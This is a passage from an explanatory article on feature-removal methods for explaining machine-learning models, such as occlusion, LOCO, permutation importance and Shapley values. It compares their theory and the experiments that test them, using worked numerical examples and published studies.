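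The 26 methods in their framework summarise the results of removing features in different ways. Some compute Shapley values, LIME fits a linear model to the results, and others search for a small set of features that keeps the prediction high on its own. Occlusion, CXPlain, PredDiff, LOCO and both kinds of permutation importance use the simplest summary, which compares the result with all features to the result with one removed.

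This breakdown shows how similar the methods are. Occlusion and CXPlain differ only in whether they measure the change in the prediction or the loss. Occlusion and PredDiff differ only in how they remove a feature, and so do permutation importance, conditional permutation importance and LOCO. If two of these last three disagree about the same data, with the same loss and original model, the cause must be how they remove the feature. The framework also reveals combinations that nobody had tried. In *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (2020), a shorter version of the work, Covert, Lundberg and Lee point out that each would be a usable new method.

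### Where the framework simplifies

Covert and colleagues had to simplify some methods to fit them into one table. They list occlusion as replacing pixels with zeros, although Zeiler and Fergus used grey. The difference may be small in practice, because many networks subtract the average pixel value from their inputs, which turns grey into roughly zero. The entry for PredDiff leaves out the marginal version of 2008 and the log-odds, though an appendix explains the log-odds. For CXPlain, they omit the step that turns its scores into shares. They count LOCO as removing a feature from a model, although they acknowledge that the refitted model's predictions don't come from the original model.

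The simplification changes permutation importance scores because the framework averages predictions, whereas shuffling averages losses. In the example below, shuffling gives a score of 2 and the framework's formula gives 1.

### One example, every method

Suppose two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The target is their sum plus noise, and the model has learned the correct rule, $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$. In one case, both features equal 2, so the model predicts 4.

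Occlusion with a baseline of zero lowers this prediction to 2, so feature 1 scores 2. Marginal removal gives the same result, because the average of $X_1$ is 0. Conditional removal uses only values of $X_1$ that occur when $X_2$ is 2. These average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the prediction falls to 3.8 and feature 1 scores 0.2. A model refitted without feature 1 also predicts 3.8, because it multiplies $X_2$ by 1.9. Feature 2 gets the same scores as feature 1.

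The next table gives the rise in expected squared error over the whole dataset. The last two columns are for a modified example in which the two features are identical.

| What one does to a feature | Correlation 0.9, $f = x_1 + x_2$ | Identical features, $f = x_1 + x_2$ | Identical features, $f = 2x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set it to zero | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 4 and 0 |
| Shuffle it (permutation importance) | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 8 and 0 |
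| Shuffle it among similar cases (conditional permutation importance) | 0.38 and 0.38 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Refit without it (LOCO) | 0.19 and 0.19 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Refit without both features | 3.8 | 4 | 4 |

In the first column, setting $X_1$ to zero adds an error equal to $X_1$, whose variance is 1. The other single-feature scores follow from Hooker and Mentch's formulas for linear models, in which conditional removal gives twice the score that refitting does. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, prove that this factor of two holds for any regression function under squared error, if the models are the best possible. With other losses, the two methods may not measure the same thing.

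Someone who saw only the two LOCO scores of 0.19 might drop both features and lose everything the model knew.

In the last two columns, the features are identical, so $x_1 + x_2$ and $2x_1$ make the same prediction for every case that can occur, and no amount of data can show which rule is right. Yet permutation importance gives scores of 2 and 2 for the first rule and 8 and 0 for the second. The rule $100x_1 - 98x_2$ would fit just as well, and its permutation scores would be 20,000 and 19,208. LOCO and conditional permutation importance give zeros for all these rules, because neither feature adds information that the other lacks.

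*Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) attributes the difference between LOCO and permutation importance to retraining, which only LOCO does. For a fixed linear model, correlation between features does not affect permutation importance. But when features are nearly identical, the data hardly determine their coefficients, so the score depends on which coefficients the training procedure happened to choose.

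### Redundant data and redundant functions

A feature can also score zero because of the function the model computes. Blücher and colleagues illustrated joint effects with the rule "$x_1$ or $x_2$", which outputs 1 if at least one of two independent features is true. When both are true, removing either feature by any method leaves the output at 1, so each scores zero.

With identical features, the redundancy is in the data, because each feature's value determines the other's. Marginal removal ignores this relationship, so it can still give large scores. In the "$x_1$ or $x_2$" case, the features are unrelated and the redundancy is in the function, so a better way of filling in missing values can't help.

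A global score partly picks up the second kind of redundancy. If each feature is true half of the time, $x_1$ matters whenever $x_2$ is false, and shuffling $x_1$ gives the wrong output in a quarter of cases. Permutation importance is then 25 percentage points for each feature, even though both local scores are zero for a case where both features are true. Redundancy in the data, however, can reduce LOCO and conditional scores to zero even over the whole dataset.

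The distinction helps to explain the blank occlusion maps of the large tennis ball. A grey patch contains no information from the surrounding pixels, so the maps must be blank because the network can recognise the ball from what is left uncovered. With a generated fill, the map could also be blank because the generator had restored the missing part.

Covert and colleagues trace the idea of removal to the philosopher John Stuart Mill's *method of difference*, which identifies a cause by comparing two situations that differ in only one respect. The method is known to miss causes when another cause would have produced the same effect. If two people each put a lethal dose of poison in the same glass, removing either dose alone would not save the victim, but it would be odd to conclude that neither dose mattered.

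### The information a feature adds

Under certain conditions, a global score has an exact meaning in information theory. Suppose a classifier is optimal, so it outputs the true probability of each class given the features, $p(y \mid x)$. Suppose also that the loss is the *log loss*, $-\log_2 p(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the class that occurred. A prediction of 50% for the true class has a loss of one bit, and 25% has a loss of two bits.

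The average loss of the optimal classifier is $H(Y \mid X)$, the *conditional entropy*, which measures how uncertain the target still is when all the features are known. Conditional removal of feature $i$ averages the predictions over its possible values:

$$F(x_{-i}) = \sum_{x_i} p(y \mid x_i, x_{-i})\, p(x_i \mid x_{-i}) = p(y \mid x_{-i})$$

By the rules of probability, the result is the true probability of the class given the remaining features, so the prediction is still optimal for the information it uses. Its average loss is $H(Y \mid X_{-i})$, and the feature's score is the difference:

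$$a_i = H(Y \mid X_{-i}) - H(Y \mid X) = I(Y; X_i \mid X_{-i})$$

This is the *conditional mutual information*, the number of bits that feature $i$ adds when all the others are known. LOCO gives the same score if the refitted model is also optimal.

The result extends to continuous targets if the model outputs a probability distribution. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, if the noise has a variance of 1, each feature adds $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 1.19$, or about 0.13 bits, to the information the other provides. Together they provide $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 4.8$, or about 1.13 bits.

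Conditional mutual information is zero only if the feature and the target are independent given the other features. Log loss can therefore detect a feature that affects only the spread of the target, which squared error misses.

No trained model is optimal, and Covert and colleagues call the assumption optimistic. Whether one averages the predictions or the losses also matters more with log loss than with squared error. If the target is whether two coin tosses differ, a perfect classifier always gives the right answer a probability of 100%. Shuffling one of the tosses makes it give the wrong answer that probability half of the time, and the log loss is then infinite, as Ewald and colleagues note. Averaging the predictions before computing the loss gives a probability of 50% and a loss of one bit.

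### Scores that don't add up

Single-removal scores often don't add up to the total information that the features provide together. The table gives three small examples in bits. Every coin is fair, and different coins are independent.

| Features | Target | Single-removal scores | Sum | Total information | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two records of the same toss | That toss | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
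| Two separate tosses | Whether they differ | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Two separate tosses | Both results | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 and 1 |

In the first row, either record is enough, so neither adds anything to the other. In the second, neither toss helps without the other, so the scores count the same bit twice. The scores add up to the total only in the last row, where each feature contributes separately.

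Game theorists compare ways of sharing credit by the axioms they satisfy. If $u(S)$ is the value of a set $S$ of features, single-feature removal satisfies these three:

- *Symmetry*: two features that make the same difference to every set get the same score.
- *Dummy*: a feature that makes no difference to any set scores zero.
- *Additivity*: if one adds two values together, the scores add up as well. This is why the mean of the excess losses on single cases gives the score for the whole dataset.

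It doesn't satisfy *efficiency*, which requires the scores to add up to $u(D) - u(\emptyset)$, the difference between having all the features and having none. The Shapley value is the only score that satisfies all four axioms. CXPlain makes its shares add up to 1 by dividing each score by the total, but for two records of the same toss this would mean dividing zero by zero.

Under the dummy axiom, a feature that never matters scores zero. But single-feature removal tests only the largest sets of features, so it can also give zero to a feature that matters a great deal in a smaller set.

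Covert and colleagues describe the link to LIME through a linear model that predicts the value of a set from the features it contains. If the model is fitted only to the full set and the sets that lack one feature, with no penalty on the coefficients, its coefficients are exactly the single-removal scores. Fitting it to all the sets with particular weights gives Shapley values instead.

### A uniqueness result for conditional removal

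The framework allows any way of removing features, but Covert and colleagues prove that only conditional removal follows the laws of probability for a given distribution of the data.

The debt example from PredDiff shows why. The model's predictions average 85% for applicants with a similar income, job and age. Marginal removal also includes high debts that nobody in this group has, so it gives 75%, which contradicts the model's predictions for the group.

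A few other ways of removing a feature also obey the laws of probability, but for different data distributions. Marginal removal fits data whose features are independent, and a fixed baseline fits data where the feature always has that value. Other ways, such as the one in TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree-based models, fit no distribution. Removing a feature consistently doesn't make a bad model's predictions correct.

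The proof assumes that a prediction without a feature should estimate the target's probability (or its average, in a regression) given the remaining features. That is a natural requirement for someone who wants to learn about the data. Janzing and colleagues would reject it, because they want to know what a program outputs when somebody changes one of its inputs. Covert and colleagues accept that other kinds of removal may be better for users who care about how the model calculates its predictions. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether an explanation should be true to the model or to the data.

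They also find some support for conditional removal in psychology. Kahneman and Tversky found that when people imagine how a bad event could have turned out differently, they tend to replace something surprising with something more usual. Conditional removal similarly gives more weight to likely alternatives. This similarity may make the scores feel more natural, but it isn't evidence that they describe a model better.

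### Four repairs compared

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep correlated features from hiding each other's importance. The table applies four of them to the two features with a correlation of 0.9. In the last column, the target depends only on $X_1$, so the best model ignores $X_2$.

| Score (squared error) | Target: $X_1 + X_2$ plus noise | Target: $X_1$ plus noise |
|---|---|---|
| LOCO, for comparison | 0.19 and 0.19 | 0.19 and 0 |
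| LOCO for both features together | 3.8 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1.9 and 1.9 | 0.595 and 0.405 |
| Decorrelated LOCO | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Disentangled feature importance | 1.9 and 1.9 | 0.595 and 0.405 |

### Removing correlated features together

The simplest repair is to keep LOCO but remove several features at once. *Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) starts with one feature and computes its LOCO score. It then adds the feature most correlated with the first, computes the score of the pair, and continues until the group contains every feature. Plotting the score against group size shows how much the first score left out.

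They tested this on 1,000 simulated cases with ten features, three of which were correlated with each other at 0.95. The target depended on the product of the squares of two of these three. The correlation strongly reduced the LOCO score of a single feature, but the effect weakened as the group of features grew.

A group's score also rises when an unrelated but useful feature joins it, so a rising curve alone doesn't show redundancy. Comparing the group's score with the sum of its members' scores helps. For the two features with a correlation of 0.9, the sum is 0.38 and the joint score is 3.8. If they were independent, each would score 1 and the pair would score 2.

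A group score can't show which feature in the group matters. Following the full procedure for every feature can also take up to $d^2$ refits, or 900 for a model with 30 features.

Finding the right partners is also difficult. In an example from Du and colleagues, $X_2$ is symmetric around zero, $X_1$ is its square, and the target may depend only on $X_1$. A refitted model can compute $X_1$ from $X_2$, and it gains nothing from $X_2$ when it has $X_1$, so both features have a LOCO score of zero. Their correlation is also zero, so a search based on ordinary correlation would not pair them, though one based on a measure of non-linear dependence would. But no measure of dependence would pair the independent features in "$x_1$ or $x_2$", because their redundancy comes from the function.

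### Shapley values and the objections to them

The Shapley value averages over all groups, so there is no need to choose one. Verdinelli and Wasserman show that under squared error, the Shapley value is a weighted average of LOCO scores, computed for every smaller model the feature could be added to.

With two features, each feature has only two such scores to average. Knowing $X_1$ alone explains 3.61 of the 3.8 units of variance that both features explain together. Adding $X_1$ when $X_2$ is already known explains 0.19 more than $X_2$ alone. The average for $X_1$ is 1.9, and the two features' averages add up to 3.8.

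Verdinelli and Wasserman nevertheless advise against Shapley values for general use. They see no reason why a feature's importance should depend on its role in the smaller models, most of which predict badly, or why importance should add up to a total when features interact. They also question what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean. A LOCO score is easier to interpret because it is the rise in error when one drops the feature.

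They argue that correlation also distorts Shapley values. If a target depends on only one of ten identical features, with a coefficient of 1, each feature gets 0.1, which makes the important one look minor. If the target is instead the sum of the other nine features, the unused one gets 81/10 = 8.1. In the last column of the table, $X_2$ likewise gets 0.405 although the target doesn't depend on it.

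Computing time is another drawback. Verdinelli and Wasserman cite a result by Williamson and Feng that an accurate estimate requires sampling a number of subsets proportional to the number of cases. A large dataset can therefore require refitting the model thousands of times.

Covert and colleagues disagree. They consider the Shapley value the most complete summary of a model because it divides the whole total among the features and accounts for redundancy and interactions.

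The objection about meaning is only partly fair, since a value of 1.9 out of 3.8 is half of the explained variance. But no single experiment would produce that 1.9, while the 0.19 can be measured by deleting a column and refitting the model. The coin tosses show a more practical drawback. Each feature gets a Shapley value of 0.5 whether the two are records of the same toss, so that one can safely be dropped, or separate tosses that must be compared, so that both are needed.

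Verdinelli and Wasserman also sketch a compromise, which gives more weight to smaller models that predict well and whose features are only weakly related to the feature of interest. In two simulated examples, its scores came closer than LOCO's to a score with the effect of correlation removed, but they present it only as a proof of concept.

### Decorrelated LOCO

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, define a score that correlation doesn't affect. It is the LOCO score that a feature would have had if it had been independent of the others, with the same relationship between features and target. If $\mu(x_j, x_{-j})$ is the best prediction with all the features, the score is

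$$\psi_j = \iint \left(\mu(x_j, x_{-j}) - \mu_0(x_{-j})\right)^2 p(x_j)\,p(x_{-j})\,dx_j\,dx_{-j}$$

where $\mu_0(x_{-j})$ is the average of $\mu$ over the overall distribution of feature $j$. For the sum of two features, $\mu_0$ is just $x_2$, the difference is $x_1$, and the score is 1 whatever the correlation. In their 2023 paper, Verdinelli and Wasserman divide the score by the feature's variance, so that for a linear model it equals the squared coefficient.

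The formula treats the features as independent, so it includes the same impossible combinations that shuffling creates. The best prediction $\mu$ may be well defined for these combinations, but nobody has data to estimate it. In one of their 2023 simulations, a second feature was roughly three times the square of the feature of interest. The data lay along a curve with large empty regions on either side, and the estimated score was far too low. They call correcting for correlation a "Faustian bargain" because it replaces one kind of bias with another.

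The confidence intervals can also be unreliable. In 2021, Verdinelli and Wasserman ran 100 simulations of each of four examples, with 10,000 cases each. When they used random forests and made no assumptions about the form of $\mu$, the intervals contained the true score in 75%, 0%, 21% and 5% of the simulations. When they assumed that the feature's effect was linear in a few simple transformations of it, with interactions, and used smooth additive models for the remaining parts, the intervals contained the true score in 85% to 98% of the simulations. But under the same assumption, the intervals failed completely in one example when linear regressions were used for the remaining parts, and contained the true score in only 30% of the simulations in another when random forests were used.

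Because of these difficulties, Verdinelli and Wasserman made a more modest recommendation in 2023, which was to divide the ordinary LOCO score by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't explain. In the first example this gives 0.19/0.19 = 1, and it avoids predictions in empty regions. The correction often helps with non-linear models too. When two features are identical, the corrected score becomes zero divided by zero. They think it is reasonable that importance can't be estimated then, because the data contain no information about which copy matters.

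Even this version needs care with random forests, which increasingly underestimated the score as the correlation rose in one linear simulation. Fitting a linear regression first, and then a forest to the regression's errors, removed most of the underestimation.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues that whether importance should be free of correlation depends on what one wants it to capture. For example, a bank that wants to save money on data collection needs to know how much income and debt overlap.

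### Disentangled feature importance

Du, Roeder and Wasserman posted the first version of their method in 2025. They accept LOCO and conditional scores for choosing features, but propose another score for describing how correlated features carry a shared signal. It takes three steps:

1. Turn the features into the same number of independent hidden variables.
2. Measure the importance of each hidden variable. Because these are independent, correlation can't hide anything.
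3. Pass the importance back to the original features, with more going to a feature that changes strongly with an important hidden variable.

The first step uses *optimal transport*, which turns one distribution into another while moving the values as little as possible. For a linear target and normally distributed features, the scores match those from Genizi's 1993 method of dividing up $R^2$. With two such features, they also equal the Shapley values, which is why those two rows of the table agree.

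The method fits the prediction model only once, so it avoids LOCO's refits and the many feature subsets that Shapley values require evaluating. But it must estimate the transport, and its confidence intervals are valid only if this estimate and the prediction model improve fast enough as the data grow.

As with Shapley values, a feature can get a high score without being useful. In the last column of the table, $X_2$ gets 0.405 because it varies with $X_1$. Du and colleagues intend this, and they warn against taking a high score as evidence that a feature is indispensable or worth keeping.

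The scores also depend on how one constructs the hidden variables. Du and colleagues describe their method as a family of measures, with a different member for each choice of transport cost, hidden distribution and amount of smoothing. In their example, two features are identical and the target is their sum. They use the shared value as one hidden variable and noise as the other, which gives each feature a score of 4. If the correlation is 0.999 instead, the data are almost the same, but Genizi's formula treats the two features symmetrically and gives each a score of 1.999.

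## Experiments that compare the methods side by side

In the journal version of their paper, Covert and colleagues tested 80 explanation methods on three datasets. Sixty-eight were new combinations from their framework, each pairing a way of removing features with a way of summarising the results. They removed features by substituting a baseline value, by substituting random values drawn uniformly from the feature's range, by two versions of marginal removal, and by an approximation to conditional removal. The approximation used a second model, called a *surrogate*, trained to match the original model's predictions when some features are missing. The summaries included the single-removal score, the Shapley value, and the reverse of single removal, which adds one feature to an input that has none.

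### Census income

The first dataset describes people by 12 features, and a model made of boosted decision trees predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. With so few features, Covert and colleagues could also train a separate model for each of the 4,096 feature subsets. This gave them 30 methods to compare on 256 people.

Replacing features with baseline values or uniformly drawn values gave very different scores from the other ways of removing features. The two versions of marginal removal gave nearly identical scores, so either the features are weakly correlated or the model makes little use of their correlation. In the plotted scores for one low earner, single removal differed noticeably from the other summaries. The suspected cause is saturation, which also affects PredDiff. Across all 256 people, though, Shapley values were about as close to the single-removal scores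 as to the scores from adding one feature.

Nobody knows the correct scores for these people, so Covert and colleagues used the separately trained models as the reference. The surrogate came closest to that reference on average but occasionally made large errors. Because the refitted models differ from the original, this comparison shows only how well each shortcut imitates refitting, not which scores best describe the original model.

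### Deleting the pixels of handwritten digits

The second experiment used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Covert and colleagues trained a 14-layer convolutional network and used 25 methods to explain its loss on single images. One of the images was a 4. The gap at the top matters because closing it would make a 9. Replacing pixels with zeros can't show the gap's importance, since those pixels are already zero. Conditional removal of single pixels gave mostly noise.

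To compare the methods with numbers, they used two tests:

- *Deletion* removes the highest-scoring pixels first. If the ranking is good, the loss rises quickly, so a larger area under the loss curve is better.
- *Insertion* removes the lowest-scoring pixels first. The loss should stay low for as long as possible, so a smaller area is better. (Run backwards, this test inserts the most important pixels into a blank image, hence the name.)

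Both tests need their own way of removing pixels. Covert and colleagues tried setting them to zero, using the surrogate, and using a new network trained on images with missing pixels. The table gives the average deletion scores for 100 digits. Higher scores are better, but only scores in the same column are comparable.

| Removal in the explanation | Summary | Test with zeros | Test with the surrogate | Test with the new network |
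|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Single removal | 4.797 | 0.403 | 0.449 |
| Zeros | Shapley value | 10.286 | 0.466 | 0.690 |
| Marginal | Single removal | 4.289 | 0.875 | 1.054 |
| Marginal | Shapley value | 6.797 | 1.451 | 1.781 |
| Conditional (surrogate) | Single removal | 1.486 | 0.426 | 0.300 |
| Conditional (surrogate) | Shapley value | 4.443 | 3.151 | 3.728 |

With conditional removal in both the explanation and the test, single removal scores 0.426 and the Shapley value scores 3.151. When the new network is used for the test, single removal scores 1.054 with marginal removal but only 0.300 with conditional removal. Conditional removal, which has the best theoretical support, therefore produces the best Shapley values but some of the worst single-removal scores. Neighbouring pixels make up for a single missing pixel, so its score is close to zero. Shapley values also include what a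 pixel adds when most of its neighbours are missing.

Conditional removal, however, did best at insertion among the single-removal methods, scoring 0.044 when tested with the surrogate, compared with 0.067 for marginal removal. Its ranking therefore can't be pure noise. A likely explanation is that a pixel ranks highly only if its neighbours can't replace it. Keeping such pixels until last preserves information that no other pixel supplies, but deleting them first leaves all the redundant pixels in place. Conditional Shapley values still did better, at 0.014. Adding single pixels to an empty image also worked much better than removing them, scoring 0.016 on insertion and 1.059 on deletion.

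### Tests that copy the explanation

The table also shows that explanations score better when the test removes features in the same way they do. Shapley values computed with zeros beat the alternatives easily when the test uses zeros but do badly when it uses the surrogate, and the reverse is true of conditional Shapley values. A researcher could therefore make either method look better by choosing the test.

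The tests also favour Shapley values over single removal. They delete pixels until none are left, so they cover subsets of every size, as the Shapley value does. Single removal measures the effect of losing one pixel from a complete image, which may not predict the effect of losing it after 400 others have been deleted.

The new network does not copy any one explanation's procedure, but Covert and colleagues point out that it still favours methods close to conditional removal. It also measures how much information the pixels contain, not how the original network used them. Because the correct scores for the digits are not known, the experiment can only show which rankings do well on which test.

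### Breast cancer genes

The third experiment compared global scores. Covert and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to data from 510 breast cancer patients with tumours of different molecular subtypes, using 100 randomly selected genes to avoid overfitting. Three of their 25 methods roughly matched existing ones: permutation importance, conditional permutation importance, and SAGE, which uses Shapley values to divide a model's overall performance among its features.

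Most of the methods ranked the same gene, ESR1, first. To compare the rest of the rankings, Covert and colleagues trained new models on each method's top gene, its top two, and so on up to 20, and averaged the losses. Shapley values with the surrogate did best overall. The surrogate generally gave better results than other ways of removing features, and replacing genes with uniformly random values consistently gave poor results. Adding single genes also worked poorly, possibly because it misses interactions, although adding single pixels did well on the digits.

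The true importance of the genes is unknown. Covert and colleagues searched the literature for the genes that SAGE ranked highest and found that ESR1, CCNB2 and TXNL4B had documented links to breast cancer. They did not use such links to judge the methods, because associations are hard to verify from the literature. The retraining test measures whether a method finds a good set of genes, which again puts single removal at a disadvantage. Conditional scores can rank two redundant genes near the bottom even though a good set needs one of them.

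### Forty versions of the same test

Researchers who work with images call tests like deletion and insertion *pixel flipping*. In 2024, Blücher and colleagues measured how much the results depend on the test's setup. They built 40 versions by combining five kinds of fill, four patch sizes and two networks, and used each version to rank six explanation methods and a random ordering of the patches on 100 photographs. They got 17 different rankings of the methods when they removed the most important patches first, and 23 when they removed the least important first.

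Integrated gradients adds up the network's gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. When removed patches were filled in from other photographs, it ranked first of three methods if the most important patches were removed first, and last if the least important were removed first. With fills from a diffusion model, it ranked last in the first test and first in the second. With either fill, choosing the right removal order could therefore make the method look best.

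Blücher and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to how strongly random deletions affect the network's predictions. Suppose that deleting patches in random order gives an average class probability of 0.2 because the fill disrupts the predictions. Deleting the important patches first can then lower the average by at most 0.2, while deleting them last could raise it by up to 0.8, so the first test has little room to separate good explanations from bad ones. With a realistic fill, the random-order average might be 0.8, and the second test would have little room instead.

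Their solution is to subtract one average from the other:

$$\text{SRG} = \text{average with the least important first} - \text{average with the most important first}$$

The random average cancels out, so with any fill a random ranking scores zero, and the highest possible score is 1. Using this measure, called *symmetric relevance gain*, reduced the number of different rankings to seven. The remaining disagreements were between low-ranked methods that were next to each other in the ranking.

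A final comparison included removal-based explanations, which the 40 versions did not. It divided photographs into 25 patches and filled in the removed ones by extending the surrounding colours.

| Explanation | Fill in the explanation | Symmetric relevance gain |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | Same as the test | 0.47 |
| Shapley value | Average colour | 0.40 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | None | 0.35 |
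| PredDiff | Same as the test | 0.33 |
| Adding one patch to an empty image | Same as the test | 0.25 |

Matching the fill helped, but Shapley values with a different fill still beat PredDiff with a matching one, so the circularity can't account for the whole difference. Single removal was much closer to the Shapley value than with the digits, probably in part because neighbouring patches can't easily replace a twenty-fifth of a photograph. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the prediction backwards through the network once, did about as well as PredDiff with far less computation.

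The study shows that the combined score is more consistent, but not that it is correct, because nobody knows the true importance of the patches and 40 tests can all produce the same wrong ranking.

### Retraining before testing

Retraining the network on the altered images also stops an unfamiliar fill from affecting the test. The best-known version, ROAR ("remove and retrain", 2019), deletes the highest-scoring pixels from every image, trains a new network and measures how far the accuracy falls. Many popular explanation methods did no better on it than random deletion.

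In 2026, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that the fault lay mostly in the test. Removing the highest-scoring features first leaves those with negative scores in the image, and they can still identify the object. If a network gives "kite" and "eagle" 50% each, and a patch then raises the raw score for "kite" by 1 and for "eagle" by 2, the probability of "kite" falls to 27%. The patch therefore counts as evidence against "kite" even though it shows part of one. A retrained network can learn to recognise kites from such patches.

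Removing features by the absolute value of their scores fixes this. But informative features that the original network never used have scores near zero, and the retrained network can learn to use them. Cai and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the highest-scoring features, delete the rest and measure how much accuracy remains. To save time, they retrain only the network's last layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this is about 100 times as fast as full retraining, and it also keeps the tested network closer to the one that the scores explain.

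Their test still has no known correct scores to compare against. Like contextual PredDiff, it measures whether features are sufficient for a prediction, while removing a single feature measures whether that feature is necessary.

### Daily bicycle rentals

In a bicycle rental example, permutation importance and LOCO ranked the features of the same random forest differently. Ewald and colleagues explain what a data scientist who wants to know what drives rentals may conclude from each ranking.

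If both fitted models are optimal, a non-zero LOCO score means that the feature adds information about rentals beyond what all the other features provide. On this basis, Ewald and colleagues conclude that at least the weather, season, temperature, month, wind speed and weekday add information. Their list leaves out humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011, although they had placed both among LOCO's top six. A high permutation score supports a much weaker conclusion, because the five features at the top of that ranking may share information with other features or may not be associated with rentals at all.

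Even the LOCO conclusion needs some caution. A model that explains 90% of the variance may not be optimal, and an estimated score is almost never exactly zero, so the data scientist should also compute a confidence interval or run a statistical test. She can't check either ranking against the truth, because nobody knows how the weather and the calendar determine rentals.

Ewald and colleagues therefore added a simulation with a known answer. Feature 2 is an almost exact copy of feature 1, and neither has any connection to the target. Feature 4 is a slightly noisy copy of feature 3. The target is

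$$Y = X_4 + X_5 + X_4X_5 + \text{noise}$$

A linear regression with interactions explained 99.7% of the variance on test data, but it included the terms $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$. These terms cancel, as in the artificial model that predicts $X_1 - X_2$, but shuffling either feature breaks the cancellation and adds about 2 × 0.36² = 0.26 to the squared error. Permutation importance therefore marked both useless features as relevant. It also missed feature 3, which predicts the target well on its own, presumably because the model relied on feature 4 instead.

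LOCO and conditional permutation importance picked out only feature 5, which Ewald and colleagues count as correct. Strictly, feature 4 also adds something, because it contains noise that feature 3 lacks, but its expected LOCO score is only about 0.02, compared with 2.01 for feature 5, so it would hardly be visible on a chart. The example shows that permutation importance can give useless features credit in a very accurate model, but not how often this happens, since few real datasets contain such close copies.

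### Does a trained model ignore useless features?

In their 2025 talk *A principled framework for comparing Variable Importance*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion take a more favourable view of permutation importance. The best possible prediction function ignores any feature that adds no predictive information to the others, so shuffling that feature doesn't change the predictions. If a trained model comes close to that function, a useless feature should score about zero even when it is correlated with useful ones.

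They tested 12 importance measures on simulated data with ten features. Neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.6, and the target was

$$Y = X_0 + 2X_1 - X_4^2 + X_7X_8$$

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* used 5,000 cases, boosted decision trees and at least 50 repetitions. Permutation importance, LOCO and conditional permutation importance all gave a useless feature a score of about zero, but conditional Shapley values and two measures of how well a feature predicts the target by itself did not. For a useful feature, the LOCO score was close to half the conditional permutation score, as expected from the theory. Results with random forests, support vector machines and neural networks were similar.

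This is consistent with the regression example. With a correlation of 0.6, a useless feature is a poor substitute for a useful one, and 5,000 cases are enough for a model to learn the difference. When features are near-copies, many functions predict almost equally well, and a model may learn one that uses useless features. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, a strong correlation was enough to give a useless feature a positive permutation score. The paper reports that models also learned to ignore useless features in further tests with stronger correlations, but the theoretical result applies to the best function, while analysts work with trained models.

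On the bicycle data, permutation importance and LOCO both gave the year a score of about zero. Reyero Lobo and colleagues take this as evidence that permutation importance doesn't assign importance to irrelevant features. But the year may not be irrelevant. In the version of the data that Ewald and colleagues used, the number of days since the start of 2011 determines the year exactly, so the year could score zero even if rentals grew substantially from one year to the next.

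All the methods might have missed a real effect of the year, so the paper repeats the test with an artificial feature that is correlated with the real ones but useless by construction. It reports the same result. The talk describes a similar experiment with breast cancer data, in which half the conditional permutation score was zero for the artificial feature. Adding a useless feature to real data is a good check for false positives, but it can't show whether the scores of the real features are right.

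### Sea temperatures with known contributions

Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, built a test in which every feature's true contribution to each prediction is known. They generated artificial maps of sea-surface temperature with 460 ocean cells and correlations taken from real observations, and made nine versions by strengthening the correlations in steps. The target was a sum of 460 curves, one for each cell, so a cell's contribution is the value of its curve.

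Krell and colleagues trained 360 neural networks, ten for each combination of version and sample size. The four sample sizes ranged from 1,000 to a million maps, and the ten networks in a group differed only in their random starting weights. They then compared the true contributions with scores from SHAP and from a method that multiplies each input by its gradient. They did not run occlusion, which had performed almost identically to the gradient method in an earlier study. For a target of this form, setting one cell to zero removes exactly that cell's contribution, so removing cells one at a time would recover the true contributions if the network had learned the true function.

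Stronger correlations made agreement with the truth much more variable when the training set was small, so some maps of scores were close to the truth and others far from it. They did not lower the average agreement. With a million training maps, agreement was consistently high even under strong correlation.

The likely cause is that the networks learned different functions. Measures of how well the scores matched each network's behaviour hardly changed as the correlations increased. Combining neighbouring cells into two-by-two blocks also brought the scores much closer to the truth, which suggests that the networks mostly differed in which of several neighbouring cells they used. Maps on which the ten networks agreed tended to be closer to the truth. An analyst who doesn't know the truth could therefore train several models and distrust scores that vary a lot between them.

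Krell and colleagues knew the true contributions to the target but not what each network had learned, so their evidence about the cause is indirect. They also used only one type of network. Their target had no interactions, so the test can't show how the scores behave when cells affect the target jointly.
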